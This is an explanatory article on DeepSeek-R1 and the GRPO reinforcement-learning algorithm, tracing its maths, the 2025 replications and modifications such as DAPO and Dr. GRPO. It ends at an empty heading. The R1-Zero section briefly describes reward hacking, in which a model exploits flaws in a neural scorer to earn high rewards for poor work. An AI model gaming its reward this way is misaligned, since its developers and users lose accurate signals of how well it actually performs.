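# The influence of Daya Guo and colleagues' DeepSeek-R1 and GRPO on AI research

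## What DeepSeek had published by January 2025

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released in January 2025. It writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, often checking its own steps and starting over. DeepSeek's researchers taught it to do this largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model's attempts are scored and the model is adjusted to favour those that scored well. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the training and reports scores about level with those of OpenAI's reasoning model o1. The training used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. Daya Guo is an author of both papers.

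Anyone could download the finished models, but DeepSeek withheld the training code and nearly all of the training data. Other groups therefore had to rebuild the training process from the written description, and some started that month.

### Rewards that a program can check

Reasoning models start out as base models, which have learned only to predict text. The usual next step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers written by people or by another model. Long worked examples take a lot of time to collect, and they may also be poor training data. The DeepSeek team argue that human solutions often leave out the reflection and checking that a model would need to learn (supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version published in *Nature* later in 2025).

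Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model without example solutions. Suppose a competition problem has the answer 204. The model writes a full attempt, and a program compares its final number with 204, scoring the attempt 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The program does not grade the reasoning. Training then makes text like the successful attempts slightly more probable and text like the failed ones slightly less, and moves on to the next batch of problems. For programming tasks, the checker runs the code against test cases. The method requires someone to know the right answer or have a way to test for it, and no program exists that can test whether a short story is good.

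DeepSeek did not originate this approach. The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3*, a November 2024 paper on a family of open models, where it describes the last stage of the training recipe. OpenAI had released o1 in September 2024, and Guo and colleagues credit the o1 models with being the first to improve results by lengthening the reasoning. *Kimi k1.5: Scaling Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, by the Kimi Team at the Chinese lab Moonshot, describes closely parallel work and dates from the same month as R1. Guo and colleagues made a narrower claim, that theirs was the first open research to show that reasoning ability can come from reinforcement learning alone, with no SFT beforehand, a setup researchers now call zero RL.

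### GRPO step by step

GRPO is the procedure that turns scores into changes in the model. For each question, the current model writes a group of answers (64 of them in *DeepSeekMath*), and each answer receives a reward. The training program then works out every answer's advantage, meaning how much better or worse it scored than expected. In GRPO the group itself supplies the expectation. For answer *i* with reward rᵢ:

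Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If 2 answers in a group of 8 are correct and receive a reward of 1, while the other 6 receive 0, the mean is 0.25 and the population standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer is assigned that answer's advantage, so a good step in a wrong answer gets the same negative advantage as the mistake that made the answer wrong.

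| Correct answers out of 8 | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rare outcomes count the most, so GRPO strongly reinforces a single correct answer to a hard question. When all 8 answers are right, or all 8 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the question.

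The update itself tries to maximise the following quantity, averaged over the G answers in the group and over many questions:

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − β × (KL penalty)

Here ρᵢ is a probability ratio: the probability that the model now gives to answer *i*, divided by the probability it gave when it wrote the answer. The ratio starts at 1. Raising it for a good answer increases the total, and so does lowering it for a bad one. Clipping puts a limit on how much there is to gain. If ε is 0.2, say, a correct answer stops adding to the total once it has become 20% more probable, and a wrong one stops once it has become 20% less probable. Without that limit, repeated updates on one batch of answers could drag the model a long way on thin evidence. (Shao and colleagues made only one update per batch. The ratio is still 1 at that point, so in their runs the clip had nothing to do.)

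The KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty measures how far the model's probabilities have drifted from those of a reference copy. GRPO estimates it as x − log x − 1, where x is the reference copy's probability for the text divided by the current model's. The penalty is zero when the two probabilities are equal (x = 1) and about 0.31 when the current model has become half as likely to write the text (x = 2). The setting β controls the penalty's weight, and Shao and colleagues used 0.04. For R1's much longer training, the DeepSeek team periodically replaced the reference copy with the latest model, which let the model drift further from its starting point.

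The formula differs slightly between the two papers. Guo and colleagues compute the ratio for a whole answer, as above, while Shao and colleagues compute it for each token and then divide by the answer's length. In March 2025, other researchers began to criticize this division, among other details.

GRPO is a simplified form of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a 2017 algorithm that uses the same clipped ratio. In PPO, the expected reward comes from a second model, called the value model or critic, which is trained alongside the first to predict the final reward from a partial answer. The critic is usually about as large as the first model, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. Predicting the reward is also hard, because the answer is scored only at the end. A model that reasons at length may make a mistake and correct it a page later, so a partial answer is a poor guide to the final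 score.

The *Nature* supplement compares GRPO with PPO, which uses a value model where GRPO does not, by testing both with a 16-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on MATH, a set of competition problems. A PPO setting called λ governs how far it relies on the value model's predictions rather than the reward the answer actually received. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with λ at its common default of 0.95, but nearly caught up when the team raised λ to 1.0. On this evidence, GRPO's advantage is mostly that it is cheaper and more convenient, and a team willing to pay for the value model and tune it carefully could expect similar results.

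The 2024 paper also includes early evidence of the training's limits. Shao and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been through SFT. During training, they scored its answers with a reward model, a neural network trained to rate answers, instead of a checking program. Accuracy rose from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH and from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. Reinforcement learning raised the score under majority voting, which takes the most common of several sampled answers, but did not change pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

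So the earlier model could already find the right answers in several tries, and training made it give them more reliably. Shao and colleagues wrote that the gain did not seem to come from "the enhancement of fundamental capabilities". They suspected this was partly because they had reused questions from the SFT stage and sampled answers in a simple way. The model's answers were also limited to 1,024 tokens. A longer run on a far larger model might have produced a different result.

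### R1-Zero

In that larger run, R1-Zero, Guo and colleagues applied GRPO directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for any one token. They used a short template to instruct the model to write its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another, without telling it how to reason.

Training used two rewards. For the accuracy reward, a rule checked the final answer to a mathematics problem, or a compiler ran code against test cases. The format reward went to answers that kept their reasoning inside the required markers. The team left out neural reward models because, in long training runs, a model may learn to exploit flaws in the scorer to get high scores for poor work, which is known as reward hacking. The team also tried scoring individual reasoning steps and using a tree search like the one AlphaGo used to play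 Go, but reported that neither worked well at scale.

R1-Zero's most prominent result was on AIME 2024, a set of 30 US competition mathematics problems. Its pass@1 rose from 15.6% to 71.0% over thousands of training steps, or from fewer than 5 problems to about 21. Pass@1 here is an average over repeated samples, which reduces noise on such a small test. With a majority vote over 64 answers, the score reached 86.7%, compared with 83.3% for an early version of o1. R1-Zero was weaker than that version of o1 at programming, with an estimated rating of 1444 on the contest site Codeforces compared with 1843.

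Nature Asia's press release for the journal version gives scores of 77.9% for R1-Zero and 79.8% for R1 on a mathematics benchmark. R1's score matches its AIME 2024 result from January, but R1-Zero's is almost seven points higher than the 71.0% reported in January. The 71.0% is the relevant figure for the replications of early 2025, because it was the target those groups had. DeepSeek let outside scientists examine the models for the journal, which Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all the answers* calls a rarity for an AI company.

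R1-Zero's answers also grew during training, from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although neither reward was based on length. An intermediate version of the model stopped partway through an algebra problem and wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then went back over its steps. Guo and colleagues took this as a sign that reflection can arise spontaneously from the right incentives.

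DeepSeek-V3-Base had been trained on a great deal of mathematical and programming text, and the team acknowledge in the *Nature* supplement that some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Reinforcement learning therefore had plenty of material to select from. As a check, the team ran similar training on Qwen2-Math-7B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in August 2024, before o1 came out. It scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-following version. The method therefore probably doesn't depend on leaked o1-style reasoning, though the base model may still have picked up habits of checking and backtracking from ordinary human text.

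### The stages added for R1

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed languages within an answer. Guo and colleagues trained R1, the model meant for general use, with a longer process that was still based on reinforcement learning.

1. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base on thousands of long, readable reasoning examples. Some of these were R1-Zero outputs that human annotators had cleaned up.
2. They ran reinforcement learning on mathematics, code, science and logic, with an extra reward for the proportion of words in the target language. This made the model slightly worse at the tasks and easier to read.
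3. They had the resulting model write many answers, kept the correct ones and so collected about 600,000 reasoning examples. After adding about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and the like, they went back to DeepSeek-V3-Base and fine-tuned it on the whole set.
4. They ran reinforcement learning once more, using rule-based rewards for reasoning and neural reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness.

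R1 is therefore not an example of zero RL, although people often describe it as one. It scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 79.2% for the December 2024 version of o1. The added stages helped most on difficult code. R1-Zero solved 17% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and R1 solved 34%.

The team then used the 800,000 examples to make six smaller models, from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, by distillation, which means fine-tuning one model on the outputs of a stronger one. They also compared distillation with reinforcement learning on the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, a test relevant to anyone without DeepSeek's hardware. The model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and 72.6% after distillation from R1.

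The DeepSeek team later advised testing zero RL on large models, because their early attempts with 7-billion and 16-billion-parameter models had failed to improve on AIME. Their successful run with Qwen2-Math-7B is in tension with that advice. The base model's training data may matter more than its size, but this one run is not enough to separate the two effects.

### Guo's part and the credit for GRPO

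The R1 report lists Guo first among its individual authors, at the head of 18 "core contributors". It orders people alphabetically by first name within each role, so the order does not show who contributed most. *DeepSeekMath* lists Guo last of eleven authors and as one of four core contributors, with Zhihong Shao, Peiyi Wang and Qihao Zhu.

Palomar (2025), in *My former PhD student Junxiao Song pushing the limits with DeepSeek*, credits Song with proposing GRPO. Song is the fifth author of *DeepSeekMath* and a core contributor to R1. Palomar is a former supervisor celebrating a student's success, so the statement is some evidence of Song's role but far from a full account of who contributed what. It is safest to describe Guo as a co-author of the paper that introduced GRPO and a core contributor to the model that made it famous, rather than as the algorithm's inventor. According to TMTPost's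 *DeepSeek产品部，交给了一个量化交易员*, a contributed article from October 2026, Guo left for ByteDance in March 2026 to work on AI agents.

### What DeepSeek released and what it withheld

DeepSeek released the trained weights of R1-Zero, R1 and the six distilled models, along with code for running them, usage guidelines and a sample of data. It withheld the training code, the full set of reinforcement learning problems, the examples used in the first stage of R1's training and the 800,000 examples used to train the distilled models. The January report included the GRPO formula but not the group size or the values of ε and β.

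With the weights, outsiders could run R1, test it and collect its answers to train their own models, but they could not rerun DeepSeek's experiment. Anyone who wanted to know whether reinforcement learning alone produces this kind of reasoning had to pick a base model, assemble problems with checkable answers, and write the training code from scratch.

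## The first replications, January to May 2025

### A number game for a small model

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) published *TinyZero* on 24 January, four days after DeepSeek released R1. It repeats the R1-Zero experiment with a base model of 3 billion parameters, less than 1/200 the size of DeepSeek's. The smaller experiment can run on two graphics processors (GPUs).

The main task was Countdown, a game in which the player combines a few given numbers with basic arithmetic, using each one once, to reach a target. Given 3, 7, 8 and 25 and a target of 74, one solution is 25 × 3 − (8 − 7). Finding a solution usually takes several attempts, but a program can check one instantly by evaluating the expression. Diehl's *Training Small R1-like Reasoning Models* gives the simplest reward for such a task, which is 1 if the equation is correct and hits the target, and 0 otherwise. TinyZero combined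 an accuracy reward with a reward for the required format, according to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, a survey of the replications by Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025).

Pan's group trained several sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of models from Alibaba. The 0.5-billion-parameter model did not learn to reason. Models with 1.5 billion parameters or more learned to try a combination, check the result and try another. This happened with PPO, GRPO and PRIME, an algorithm that also estimates rewards for intermediate steps. The choice of algorithm therefore seems to have mattered less than how capable the base model was. A run cost less than $30.

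The group cautioned that they had shown this only for Countdown, not for reasoning in general. That is a serious limit, because there is hardly any way to play Countdown except to guess, check and guess again. A model that learns to do this in Countdown won't necessarily do it on an algebra problem.

### Training on R1's answers

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, set out to rebuild all of R1. It started a project called Open-R1 within days of the release, as Fortune (2025) reported. The project page, Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025), lists three steps:

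1. Collect R1's answers and use them to reproduce DeepSeek's small distilled models.
2. Reproduce the reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero, which would probably require large new sets of problems in mathematics, reasoning and code.
3. Take a base model through a complete multi-stage process, as DeepSeek did for R1.

Hugging Face also tried to reproduce DeepSeek's reported scores using DeepSeek's own models. The R1 report does not give the number of answers sampled per question on each test, so an exact match was unlikely. Using 64 answers per problem on AIME 2024, Hugging Face measured 50.8% for the distilled 7-billion-parameter model, compared with DeepSeek's 55.5%, and 63.0% for the 70-billion-parameter model, compared with 70.0%. Two of the smaller models scored slightly higher than DeepSeek had reported.

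In February 2025 the team released 220,000 of R1's solutions to mathematics problems, and in March 100,000 solutions to programming problems from Codeforces. On 26 May it released Mixture-of-Thoughts, a set of 350,000 verified reasoning traces from R1 in mathematics, code and science, and declared step 1 complete. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on this set, OpenR1-Distill-7B, came close to DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size:

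| Test | OpenR1-Distill-7B | DeepSeek's distilled 7B, measured by Hugging Face | DeepSeek's distilled 7B, reported by DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 52.7 | 51.3 | 55.5 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 89.0 | 93.5 | 92.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 52.8 | 52.4 | 49.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 39.4 | 37.4 | 37.6 |

Hugging Face's copy leads by 1.4 points on AIME, which is less than half a problem out of 30, and it has no lead over the score that DeepSeek reported. Its 4.5-point deficit on MATH-500 is about 22 problems out of 500, which is harder to attribute to chance. Hugging Face's claim to have replicated the model's reasoning is fair overall, but the copy looks somewhat weaker on the easier competition problems.

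Other groups did the same with larger models. According to the survey, a project called AM fine-tuned the Qwen2.5-32B base model on 1.4 million examples and scored 72.7% on AIME 2024, against 72.6% for DeepSeek's distilled model from the same base. A project called LIMO reached 57.1% with only 817 carefully chosen examples, although it started from a version of Qwen that could already follow instructions. Zhang and colleagues found that only two of these groups, LIMO and Light-R1, reported removing test questions from their training data. The Light-R1 team found that several public datasets, including Open-R1's, overlapped with MATH-500.

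Hugging Face has not reported completing steps 2 and 3. The team did run GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B in April 2025, and its logbook, *Training R1-Zero-like models with Open R1* (2025), records that training was, surprisingly, more stable without the KL penalty. But as of May 2026 the project page still described Open-R1 as a work in progress, marked only step 1 as complete and listed no news after 26 May 2025. The project looks dormant. SourcePulse's *open-r1*, an activity record from September 2026, dates the last code change to five months earlier and shows no new issues or proposed changes in the previous 30 days.

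Reproducing the distillation was also less informative than reproducing the reinforcement learning. Distillation trains a model on R1's answers, so its success shows that those answers make good training material, but not whether an outside group could produce such reasoning with reinforcement learning alone.

### Reinforcement learning without R1's help

StepFun, a Chinese AI company, released Open-Reasoner-Zero on 18 February 2025. Interconnects' *Recent reasoning research* calls it the first thorough replication of reinforcement learning on a base model in which the answers also grew much longer. StepFun started from Qwen2.5-32B and assembled 129,000 problems, 72,000 of them mainly from Open-R1's February dataset. It left out proofs and multiple-choice questions, which are hard for a program to check reliably. Unlike DeepSeek, StepFun released its training code and data along with the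 weights, as RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* notes.

DeepSeek had run its own reinforcement learning on the same base model and reported 47.0% on AIME 2024. Open-Reasoner-Zero scored 48.1%, a difference equal to a third of one problem. This showed that an outside group could match DeepSeek's result, at least on a model about a twentieth the size of R1-Zero. The replications in the survey used models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and none repeated DeepSeek's run on the 671-billion-parameter model.

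StepFun replicated the result without GRPO, using ordinary PPO with λ set to 1. DeepSeek's comparison later showed that PPO performed nearly as well as GRPO at this setting. StepFun also rewarded only correct answers, having found that a well-designed prompt was enough for the model to learn the format.

Of the 15 reinforcement learning replications in the survey's overview, five used standard GRPO and three used standard PPO: Open-Reasoner-Zero, TinyZero and the first version of SimpleRL, a project at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. The other seven used modified versions or related algorithms. One of these was DAPO, which came out of ByteDance. The survey's text correctly credits DAPO to Yu and colleagues, but its tables mistakenly credit it to Guo.

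| Replication | Starting model | Algorithm | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Qwen2.5-32B base | PPO | 48.1 |
| SimpleRL, first version | Qwen2.5-Math-7B base | PPO | 36.7 |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | Xiaomi's MiMo-7B base | GRPO | 56.4 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B | GRPO | 43.1 |
| Light-R1-14B | 14B model fine-tuned on R1's answers | GRPO | 74.0 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | DeepSeek's distilled 32B | GRPO | 79.7 |

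These scores don't show which algorithms are better, because the starting models and training problems also differ. MiMo, with 7 billion parameters, outscored the 32-billion-parameter Open-Reasoner-Zero, which fits the suspicion that a base model's training data matters more than its size.

The last three models in the table were trained on R1's answers before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning then raised the score of DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model from 28.9% to 43.1% and that of its 32-billion-parameter model from 72.6% to 79.7%. These gains are useful to anyone who wants a strong small model, but they are weak evidence of whether reinforcement learning can produce long reasoning by itself.

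### The same training on ten base models

Most of the early zero RL experiments used Qwen2.5. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, the March follow-up to SimpleRL, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) argued that these models are a poor test because the base models already follow instructions and check their own work. The team attributed this to the large amount of machine-written text in their training data. A researcher who sees a trained Qwen model checking its answers, as in TinyZero, may therefore be seeing behavior that the model already had before RL.

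The team ran GRPO with the same settings on ten base models: six from the Qwen2.5 family, two from Mistral, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Math-7B. They trained each model on about 8,000 problems from GSM8K and MATH, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. All ten improved. The table shows eight of them, with each model's average score on six mathematics tests and, separately, its AIME 2024 score averaged over 32 attempts.

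| Base model | Six-test average, before | After | AIME 2024, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 5.3 | 18.6 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6 | 22.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 11.3 | 29.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 27.6 | 49.6 | 0.5 | 13.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 12.1 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 40.3 | 55.2 | 0.3 | 15.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-7B | 37.2 | 59.5 | 8.6 | 24.0 |
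| Qwen-2.5-32B | 45.9 | 61.9 | 4.5 | 27.2 |

Llama's average score doubled, but more than half of the gain came from the grade-school problems in GSM8K, where it rose from 39.7% to 79.2%, and it did not improve on AIME. Mistral-Small-24B made real progress on hard problems too, so the effect isn't limited to Qwen.

AIME scores from a single run can also be misleading. After training, Qwen-2.5-Math-7B scored 40.0% in one run but averaged only 24.0% over 32 runs. The first SimpleRL's score of 36.7% equals 11 of the 30 problems, which suggests that it also came from a single run.

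#### Longer answers and self-checking

DeepSeek had presented the increasing length of R1-Zero's answers together with the model's tendency to recheck its work. Zeng and colleagues measured the two separately. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label four behaviours in the answers: verifying a result, backtracking, setting subgoals and working through cases.

Answers grew longer in nine of the ten models, but for different reasons. In Mistral-Small-24B, verification and backtracking went from appearing in almost no answers to appearing in about half. Qwen-2.5-7B and 32B showed these behaviours from the start, and the rates barely changed as the answers lengthened. Mistral-7B often produced incoherent mixed-language text until it hit the length limit. Length alone is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to check itself. A single model labelled the behaviours, but a few labelling errors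 could not explain a rise from near zero to half.

#### Format rewards and difficulty

The team left out DeepSeek's format reward, but also tested a strict version that gave −1 to any answer that didn't put its result in a specified box. Many base models can't yet follow such an instruction, so they lose points even when their result is correct.

Suppose that, under the strict format rule, two of eight answers are correct but unboxed and receive −1, while the other six are boxed but wrong and receive 0. GRPO then gives the correct answers an advantage of about −1.73 and the wrong ones about +0.58, so training pushes the model towards boxed wrong answers. Llama-3.1-8B's training collapsed under this rule, and even Qwen-2.5-7B, which could follow the format from the start, got worse later on.

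The training problems also had to be the right difficulty for the model. Mistral-7B did worse as the problems got harder, and on the hardest set its answers got longer but no more accurate. Qwen-2.5-7B did worse as the problems got easier. The likely explanation is that GRPO provides no training signal when the answers in a group are all wrong or all right.

Zeng and colleagues also tried fine-tuning Mistral-Small-24B on short worked solutions before reinforcement learning. The model started with a higher score than it did without fine-tuning but finished with a lower one, and more fine-tuning made the final score worse. This is evidence against fine-tuning on short solutions first, but not against DeepSeek's recipe, because R1's first stage used long reasoning examples.

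#### More problems solved, or the same ones more reliably

Shao and colleagues had found in 2024 that reinforcement learning left pass@k unchanged, but Zeng and colleagues found that it raised pass@k for Mistral-Small-24B. On AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, another competition test, the trained model's pass@k was 13 to 30 points above the base model's for values of k up to 128. They concluded that training had improved the model's underlying reasoning ability.

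Shao and colleagues trained a model that had already learned to write proper solutions through SFT, while the other study started with a raw base model, which often fails to stop or to follow instructions. Some of Mistral's gain could come from fixing such failures. But even a model with these problems should produce some readable answers in 128 attempts, so this probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The result covers only one model and two small tests, and from April 2025 other researchers disputed the general conclusion.

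### GRPO in the training libraries

These experiments became easier to run as GRPO appeared in training libraries, which are packages of ready-made code. The user supplies a model, a set of questions and a reward function. In one GRPO step, the library then does the following:

1. It takes a batch of questions and has the current model write a group of answers to each. Researchers call this the rollout phase. Writing long answers is slow, so libraries often use a separate program built for fast generation, such as vLLM. Open-R1's setup for several machines reserves one of them for this job.
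2. It runs the reward function on every answer. For mathematics this may mean comparing two numbers, and for programming it means running the code in an isolated environment.
3. It compares the rewards within each group to get the advantages.
4. It calculates the probability of each token under the current model and, if there is a KL penalty, under the reference copy.
5. It computes the GRPO objective, adjusts the model's weights and passes the new weights to the generation program for the next batch.

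A PPO step must also run and train the value model.

Hugging Face added GRPO to its library TRL at the end of January 2025. Its documentation, *GRPO Trainer*, credits the method to *DeepSeekMath* and lists Guo among that paper's authors. Verl, a library from ByteDance's cloud business Volcengine, added GRPO in version 0.2, which Volcengine's *Releases* dates to 15 February. Pan, whose group had built TinyZero on verl, is listed as a contributor to that version. On 25 May, a post listed in Hugging Face's *TRL* documentation announced GRPO support through Liger, a collection of memory-saving GPU code.

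Both libraries, verl and TRL, continued to support GRPO. According to verl-project, a group called Mind Lab used verl in December 2025 to train a trillion-parameter model on 64 GPUs with GRPO and LoRA, a technique that adjusts only a small set of added weights. In TRL's 2026 documentation, Hugging Face lists GRPO as a regular training method and marks PPO as experimental. Open-Reasoner-Zero succeeded with PPO, so this difference in status probably reflects GRPO's convenience more than better results.

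## Changes to GRPO from March 2025

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), from Tsinghua University and ByteDance's AI research division, ByteDance Seed, applied plain GRPO to Qwen2.5-32B and reached only 30% on AIME 2024. DeepSeek had reported 47% with the same base model. They suggested in *DAPO* that the R1 report had left out details that matter in large training runs. StepFun had already matched DeepSeek's score on this model, but with PPO.

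The group responded with a modified algorithm, DAPO (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization). It reached 50% in half as many training steps as DeepSeek's run. They released the code, built on verl, and about 17,000 training problems.

### What DAPO changes

In the plain GRPO run, the answers within some groups soon became nearly identical, which left the algorithm little to compare. Yu and colleagues blamed the clipping limit, which lets training reinforce the model's usual choices but barely raise the probability of unusual ones. At the usual setting of 0.2, one batch of answers can raise a token's probability from 0.01 to only 0.012. For a token at 0.9, the limit is 1.08, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1.

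DAPO raises the upper limit to 0.28, so the rare token's probability can rise from 0.01 to 0.0128 in one batch. The difference compounds over batches. If training pushed the token to the limit every time, going from 0.01 to 0.1 would take 13 batches at the old limit and 10 at the new one. The lower limit stays at 0.2, because loosening it could push the probabilities of rare tokens to zero. Clipping matters more in DAPO than in *DeepSeekMath*, because the DAPO team made 16 updates per batch of answers instead of one.

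DAPO also discards groups in which the answers are all correct or all wrong, because they give GRPO no signal, and keeps sampling new questions until the batch is full. As the model improves, more groups contain only correct answers, so without the extra sampling each batch would have fewer useful groups. The extra sampling added little to the total training time, partly because the model needed fewer steps.

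GRPO averages the loss (the quantity that training minimises) within each answer and then across answers, so a token in a 10,000-token answer counts a twentieth as much as a token in a 500-token one. Yu and colleagues found that this did too little to discourage long answers full of repetition or gibberish, so DAPO averages over all the tokens in the group, which gives each token the same weight.

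Answers that hit the length limit are usually marked as failures, which can punish sound reasoning for being unfinished. The team first tried ignoring these answers, which made training more stable. They then added a gradual penalty that starts at 16,384 tokens and grows to −1 at 20,480, so an answer of 18,432 tokens loses half a point.

Finally, DAPO drops the KL penalty, which keeps a model close to its starting point. A model learning to reason at length has to move far from that point, so the team considered the penalty unnecessary.

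The team added most of these changes one at a time and measured AIME 2024 accuracy, averaged over 32 attempts:

| Training set-up | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| + ignoring answers cut off by the length limit | 36 |
| + higher upper clipping limit | 38 |
| + gradual length penalty | 41 |
| + averaging over tokens | 42 |
| + discarding all-right and all-wrong groups | 50 |

Discarding groups appears to help most, with a gain of 8 points. But the changes were added one at a time, so each gain depends on the order. Discarding was added to a run that already had the other changes, and it might have added more or less to plain GRPO. The table has no separate row for removing the KL penalty or for the team's rewriting of the training problems so that every answer is a whole number, which makes checking more reliable. For example, a problem with the answer 11 − 2√6 became one that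 asks for 11 + 2 + 6 = 19.

### Discarded groups and hard questions

Every answer in a group can be wrong by bad luck. If a model solves a question 10% of the time, all 8 answers in a group will be wrong 43% of the time, and all 16 in a larger group 19% of the time. In *Reinforce-Ada*, Xiong, Ye and colleagues (2025) object that DAPO uses compute to generate these answers and then discards them, and that a model may never learn to solve hard questions if DAPO keeps discarding them. As evidence, they report that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 26.5% of a set of problems in one attempt but 81.3% in at least one of 256 attempts, so it could sometimes solve most of the problems it failed in a single attempt.

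Discarding a group of answers that are all wrong loses no training signal, because plain GRPO learns nothing from such a group either. But it does give up the chance to find a correct answer with a few more tries. Reinforce-Ada samples more answers to hard questions, for instance by continuing until it has a set number of correct ones. Xiong and colleagues report that this made training up to twice as fast as GRPO for the same total amount of sampling.

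Gan, Li and colleagues (2026) make a different criticism in *Learning from Hard Prompts*. They calculate that, for a question the model solves 10% of the time and groups of 8, discarding groups nearly doubles the size of the average advantage for wrong answers but barely changes it for correct ones. They argue that the model therefore learns to avoid particular mistakes instead of learning from its rare successes. The calculation is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow. The average for wrong answers grows only because it no longer includes the zeros from all-wrong groups. Within any group that DAPO keeps, the advantages still add up to zero.

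Their experiment is better evidence. They doubled the advantage of correct answers whenever fewer than half of the answers in a group were correct. The average score on seven mathematics tests was about 5 points higher than DAPO's with both a 4-billion-parameter and an 8-billion-parameter model.

### Dr. GRPO and the growth in answer length

Four days after the DAPO paper, researchers at Sea AI Lab and two Singapore universities published *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025). They argued that two divisions in the GRPO formula distort training.

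One is the division by answer length. Suppose two wrong answers each have an advantage of −0.58, and one is 100 tokens long and the other 1,000. Each token of the short answer receives −0.0058 and each token of the long one −0.00058, a tenth as much. Training therefore favors longer answers when they are wrong and shorter answers when they are correct.

The other is the division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. For example, if a model answers one question correctly in 1 of 8 attempts and another in 4 of 8, the absolute values of the advantages for the harder question total 44% of those for the easier one without the division, and 66% with it.

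Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") removes both divisions. Liu and colleagues compared it with GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model. Answers got longer under both algorithms while the reward was rising, but under GRPO they kept getting longer after the reward levelled off. Dr. GRPO reached similar accuracy with much shorter wrong answers, so its benefit was saving computation.

This complicates DeepSeek's account of R1-Zero, in which answers grow longer as reasoning improves. Some of the growth in answer length in replications may come from GRPO's division by answer length. The criticism also applies to PPO runs, because Liu and colleagues found the same division in five PPO implementations, including those of TRL, verl and Open-Reasoner-Zero. It is less clear whether it applies to R1-Zero itself, since the formula in the R1 report does not divide by length.

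The difficulty effect looks modest in practice. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) simulates training on 6,000 questions with realistic starting difficulties. Questions with a success rate below 10% or above 90% accounted for 17.0% of the total update under GRPO and 14.3% under Dr. GRPO. Extra weight on hard questions may not be a fault, since Reinforce-Ada is designed to increase it.

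#### A 43.3% score and the base models behind it

Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with Dr. GRPO for 27 hours on eight GPUs and reported 43.3% on AIME 2024, a record for a model of that size. That score is 13 problems out of 30, which suggests a single attempt at each. Zeng and colleagues trained the same base model with plain GRPO and reported a single run that solved only one problem fewer, though that run was well above their 32-run average.

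The team's tests of base models before reinforcement learning may matter more. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% on five mathematics tests when given only the question, 26.5% with Qwen's own prompt template and 0.0% with DeepSeek's. When training starts with an unsuitable template, a large gain can come partly from restoring an ability that the template had suppressed.

They also ran DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, on 500 MATH questions. The base model already wrote remarks such as "Aha" and "wait", and suggested checking the problem again. R1-Zero did this more often, but its answers with such remarks were not necessarily more accurate than those without. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have amplified a habit the base model already had, which weakens DeepSeek's suggestion that reflection arose spontaneously during training.

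### GSPO and CISPO

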